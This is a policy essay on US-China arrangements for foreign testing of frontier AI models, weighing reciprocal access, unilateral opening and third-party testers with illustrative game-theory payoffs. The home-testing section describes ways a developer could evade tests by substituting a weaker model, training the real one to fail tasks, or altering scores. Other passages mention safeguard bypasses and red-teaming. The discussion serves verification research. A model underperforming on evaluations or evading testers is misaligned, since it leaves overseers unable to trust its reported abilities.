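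The trade truce is due to expire in January. If American officials thought the deal had less than an even chance of surviving to the next round, they would do better to break it, even if they were perfectly patient. Beijing could make them more willing to keep it by telling its developers to stop publishing weights, which would reduce f to zero and return the American threshold to 1/4. Unfortunately, this gives China an incentive to close models that the rest of the world can now examine.

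### If the opener substitutes a weaker model

An opener could also cheat by showing testers a weaker model than the one it plans to use. Suppose that the substitute costs nothing to show and teaches the tester nothing. The cheat then gets 4 a round instead of 3 until the tester notices, which happens with probability p each round. Honesty pays if p is at least:

(c − s)(1 − d) / (d(b + 2s − c))

For the side with f = 2, the last bracket loses f, which makes the required p larger.

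| | Side with no public weights to fall back on | Side with f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest d at which it keeps the deal | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Smallest p if d = 0.8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Smallest p if d = 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 (certain detection) |

So testers need not be very good at catching a substitute model, provided both sides care about the future. A Chinese developer that later published its weights would be fairly easy to check, because testers could ask the downloaded model the same questions. A closed American model would be much harder to check, because Chinese testers would have to compare it with a public version that its developer bans them from using. The side with the weaker reason to be honest would thus also be harder to catch, although American companies also have to worry about courts, journalists and their own staff, which the game does not include.

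The closest published game concerns a different agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI, and calculates how much monitoring would stop either from secretly continuing. Each country's payoff, again illustrative, is 3.2 if it advances while the other waits, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Monitoring needs to catch a secret advance only about 32% of the time, because a 32% chance of an open race (1.0) and a 68% chance of advancing alone (3.2) average out to about 2.5, the same as complying.

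At that level of monitoring, though, 68% of secret advances would still succeed. Such deterrence removes the incentive to cheat but doesn't protect anyone from a government that cheats anyway. The same is true of the 1/12 chance of detection per round in the access game. A developer that swapped in a weaker model despite the odds would go undetected for 11 rounds on average.

Gan also finds that such an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme that would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start would need less than six after two years. Faster catch-up requires more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the deal. In his example, the agreement can last up to 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any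 agreement. When the follower's computing power is closer to the leader's, the limit can fall to 2.5 months.

A testing agreement might become less useful over time in a similar way. In the access game, b, c and s are fixed, but a warning about a model's hacking ability is worth less if a rival will have the same ability a few weeks later. Both sides might therefore have reason to sign an agreement but not to renew it.

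### Why Britain's one-sided access has lasted

UK AISI tests American models before release, and Britain has no comparable unreleased models to offer in return. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. If the game-theoretic model is roughly right, something must make up for what the American developers lose by giving access.

The payment is probably the testers' labour. British specialists looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, work the company would otherwise have to pay for or do without. The cost, c, is also low, since UK AISI does not sell models and Britain is a close ally. For a company such as OpenAI, s might exceed c even without payment. This is an inference from the parties' behaviour, because the terms of their agreements are not public.

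One-sided access also has drawbacks for the American government, which can stop it even if the developer is content. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer to avoid compliance problems, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The government said it had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw minor, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting the company, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

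Within three days Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Britain could only ask, whereas a country with reciprocal access could have threatened to close its own models. Britain was in the same position in the autumn, until Washington dropped its request that companies withhold new models. By then the British government was preparing to press for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

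British ministers seem to understand the weakness. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords after the June suspension, said that Britain wanted to "bring to the table technologies that no one else can do without". She was talking about Britain's wider dependence on American technology, but her words also describe a side payment well.

Chinese open-weight releases are a much larger case of one-sided opening. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that American companies including Airbnb, Perplexity and DoorDash use Chinese models. He also cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. This opening has lasted because it helps Chinese companies win users, so it could end if they found a better way to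 make money or if Beijing decided that the harm to national security was too great.

In one Cold War case, the shared benefit was enough to motivate one-sided help. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by accident, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Opening a model unilaterally is harder, because a developer that admits testers shows them what its product can do, whereas the Americans handed over a safety device.

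### What could pay China

Access to the American market is the most promising benefit to offer Chinese developers in return for testing. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body set safety standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors test models against them. American cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. A Chinese developer would open each new model to the auditors and keep its American customers in return. This benefit would recur with each release, as the game requires.

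But Washington would first have to create the barrier it then offered to lift, and Beijing could reasonably call that coercion. The offer would also need political support in the United States. MacCarthy wrote in July that US authorities were moving towards blocking Chinese models, and certifying a model's behaviour would not address the concerns about Chinese data law that led to the DeepSeek order.

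**Advanced chips** look less promising. On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That week Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. After the trip he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, KJZZ reported.

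The best chip that Chinese buyers can get under an American licence is Nvidia's H200. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Bessent as saying that few have ordered it because China is building its own. The chips on offer therefore give China little reason to open its models, and Washington is not offering better ones. Chips would also be a poor way to secure lasting access, because they cannot be taken back after delivery and China would have less reason to keep opening its models once it had enough of them.

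Any promise would also depend on a weakened president. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he promised. Because the next Congress could cancel a deal, Chinese negotiators would probably want the United States to deliver its side first, while American negotiators would want China to go first.

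That leaves access to American models, which would make the arrangement reciprocal, although Anthropic has already turned down a Chinese think tank.

### The case for reciprocity

*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) contains the most direct published proposal for mutual testing, a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". Each member would inspect the others' foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) through structured evaluations and red-teaming. The original Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory.

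That treaty also limited what inspectors could see. The observed country could check the aircraft before the flight or supply its own, and the sensors had a fixed resolution. In an AI version, the two sides could agree on the questions in advance and give testers a grade for each kind of risk instead of the model's full answers. This would lower c without removing all of b.

Reciprocity gives each side access it can withhold from the other, leverage that Britain lacks. Chinese leaders could also defend it at home much more easily than inspection by Americans alone, since both governments say their relations are based on fairness between equals.

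However, equal access would expose more on the American side. American companies have the stronger models and keep nearly all of the best ones closed, so early access would show Chinese testers abilities that they could not otherwise study. If that raised the American loss per round from 2 to 4, mutual opening would be worth only 1 a round to the American side, less than the 2 it already gets from published Chinese weights. The deal would then not be worthwhile for the American side, however patient it was. I expect American developers to make roughly this argument.

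Bucknall and colleagues note that a rival could improve its own models with the elicitation techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance. For instance, the instruction to "think step by step" raised models' scores on many tasks and is now part of how some reasoning models work. A joint test may also require privileged access to the model and the testing system, which a hostile partner could tamper with. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May 2026 that AI talks with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. Senators Andy Kim and James Lankford were more open to talks.

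Open Skies is not an encouraging precedent either. The treaty gave the United States and Russia equal rights, but the United States left in 2020 after deciding that the treaty put it at a disadvantage, and Russia followed in 2021.

### The case for opening alone

A Chinese developer with a nearly finished open-weight model might reasonably open it to foreign testers without asking for anything in return. It will release the weights to everyone in a few weeks, so it loses little by allowing early testing. If c fell to 1 in the game, opening alone would break even. The testers might also find a serious problem in time for the developer to fix it.

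Developers have the least to lose by sharing the models that foreign testers would gain least from seeing early. Testers would learn far more from closed models and unpublished stronger versions, which developers have the most to lose by showing. Everyone would share the safety benefits, including the developer's competitors, but only the developer would risk a ban if the results were bad.

One-sided access would therefore probably work best if China granted it occasionally, for particular models. It would do little to establish regular access that foreign governments could count on.

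### The case for no access

The Trump adviser David Sacks has argued bluntly against any deal. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. He contrasted AI with the Cold War, when the United States could check Soviet compliance with nuclear agreements. He was talking about promises to slow AI development, but the argument also applies to testing, because a tester connecting remotely can't know whether the model it reaches is the one it needs to test.

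According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI. This gives his view some support.

The best reply is that verification does not have to be perfect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superintelligence, points out that a state needs only enough confidence in the other side's compliance to make cooperation the better choice. That level is always below certainty and falls as the benefits of cooperation grow. The paper also argues that satellites and other intelligence methods could easily spot the huge data centres a superintelligence project would need. In the access game, a 1/12 chance of catching a substitute is enough for a patient side.

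This answers Sacks better on testing than on slowing down. Testing a declared model produces some evidence even when trust is low, and if the model is open-weight, the testers can check that evidence later. But a satellite image of a data centre does not show what the models inside can do, and testers cannot test a model that the developer never mentions. If the main worry is a secret Chinese model, opening the declared ones to testers would do almost nothing to address it.

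The speed of the response matters too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a verified agreement can look fragile because either side can leave suddenly, but that early detection lets the other side respond before a cheater builds a large lead. Hosted access allows a fast response, because the side giving access can cut the connection within minutes. Threatening to end access has little force once a developer has sent its weights abroad. Of the four legal routes for a foreign test, remote access to servers in China is therefore attractive for strategic as well as legal reasons.

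### Sharing methods only

Governments could also aim for less than access. The least demanding option is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. Neither side would reveal a model, so the shared benefit might well outweigh the drawbacks without any compensation.

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas where rivals could cooperate, and judge shared protocols and research on verification less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluation methods. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and could cover a common definition of an AI incident or security standards for protecting model weights. Evaluations for dangerous abilities are more sensitive, because a developer could also use a good test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better.

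Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support, though he thought dialogue could still build confidence, according to VOA. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told VOA that how long the incident channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. The same would presumably apply to an exchange on testing.

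Under this option, neither government verifies anything about the other's particular models. Both could adopt the same excellent test, and neither would know whether the other had used it or what the scores were.

### Running each other's tests at home

A more ambitious arrangement would have each side run the other's tests on its own models and report the scores, so no foreigner would have access to the models. For example, CAISI could write 200 hacking tasks and send them to a Chinese laboratory. The laboratory would record a digital fingerprint of the weights, run the tasks before release, and send back its scores with the fingerprint.

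None of the published proposals described here sets out this exact exchange, but Bucknall and colleagues discuss two techniques that would help. Verifiable audits would let outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate, and perhaps that a developer trained a given model on a given dataset. Secure test environments, which early experiments suggest are possible, could keep the questions private. Without one, CAISI would need new tasks each time.

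The arrangement suits Chinese open-weight models well because CAISI can test the published weights itself. If the laboratory reported a score of 30% and CAISI measured 45%, a gap that large on 200 tasks would rarely be due to chance. CAISI could then check the fingerprint and the test settings before accusing anyone. The discovery would come too late to influence that release, but the laboratory would lose its credibility for the next one, which is enough to keep reporting honest in a repeated game.

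Nobody outside the laboratory could repeat a test of a closed model. The laboratory might run a weaker model, train the real one to fail the tasks, or change the scores. American companies would face the same suspicion in China, where testers could hardly check their closed models.

### Joint tests of a public model

Two governments can also practise on a model that both can download, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models or OpenAI's gpt-oss. The American and British institutes began in a similar way. In 2024 they announced plans for at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, along with possible staff exchanges, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). By that December they had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

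Two allies made that progress in a few months with a willing company, so China and the United States should expect to take much longer. The Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, may be a better comparison for rivals. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping later arms control agreements.

Competing companies have tried something similar. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a pilot exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models. Both are American companies subject to the same courts, and neither had to worry that the other's government would use the results against it.

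A joint test on a public model would show whether the two sides' methods give the same answers, and neither side would give up much because neither would reveal a secret. It would provide no information about unreleased models, but people could easily mistake it for real access to them, especially if leaders announced it at a summit.

### A third-country or multilateral tester

A tester that belonged to neither government might reduce the drawbacks of access for both. For example, a Singaporean institution could supervise servers in Singapore and report grades to each government without sharing the answers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares testing by AI safety institutes with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities.

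*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. It finds that some set up institutions to monitor members while others rely on voluntary compliance, and it recommends looking for methods that balance openness against security and commercial secrecy. This balance is harder to strike when testing AI abilities than when inspecting uranium, because an inspector can weigh uranium, but a model's score depends on the testers' questions, tools and effort.

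MacCarthy's certification scheme is the most practical of these proposals because it could start with American rules and let China adopt similar ones or rely on the American system. But American enforcement would make the "neutral" body look less neutral to Beijing. Hosting rules would also not cover a developer that published its weights on a Chinese site or sold a closed model from its own servers.

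A treaty-based tester is further away. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Even under such a treaty, testers could examine only the models that governments or companies declared. To look for others, they would need to inspect data centres and training records, which would reveal far more of both sides' secrets than testing a single model.
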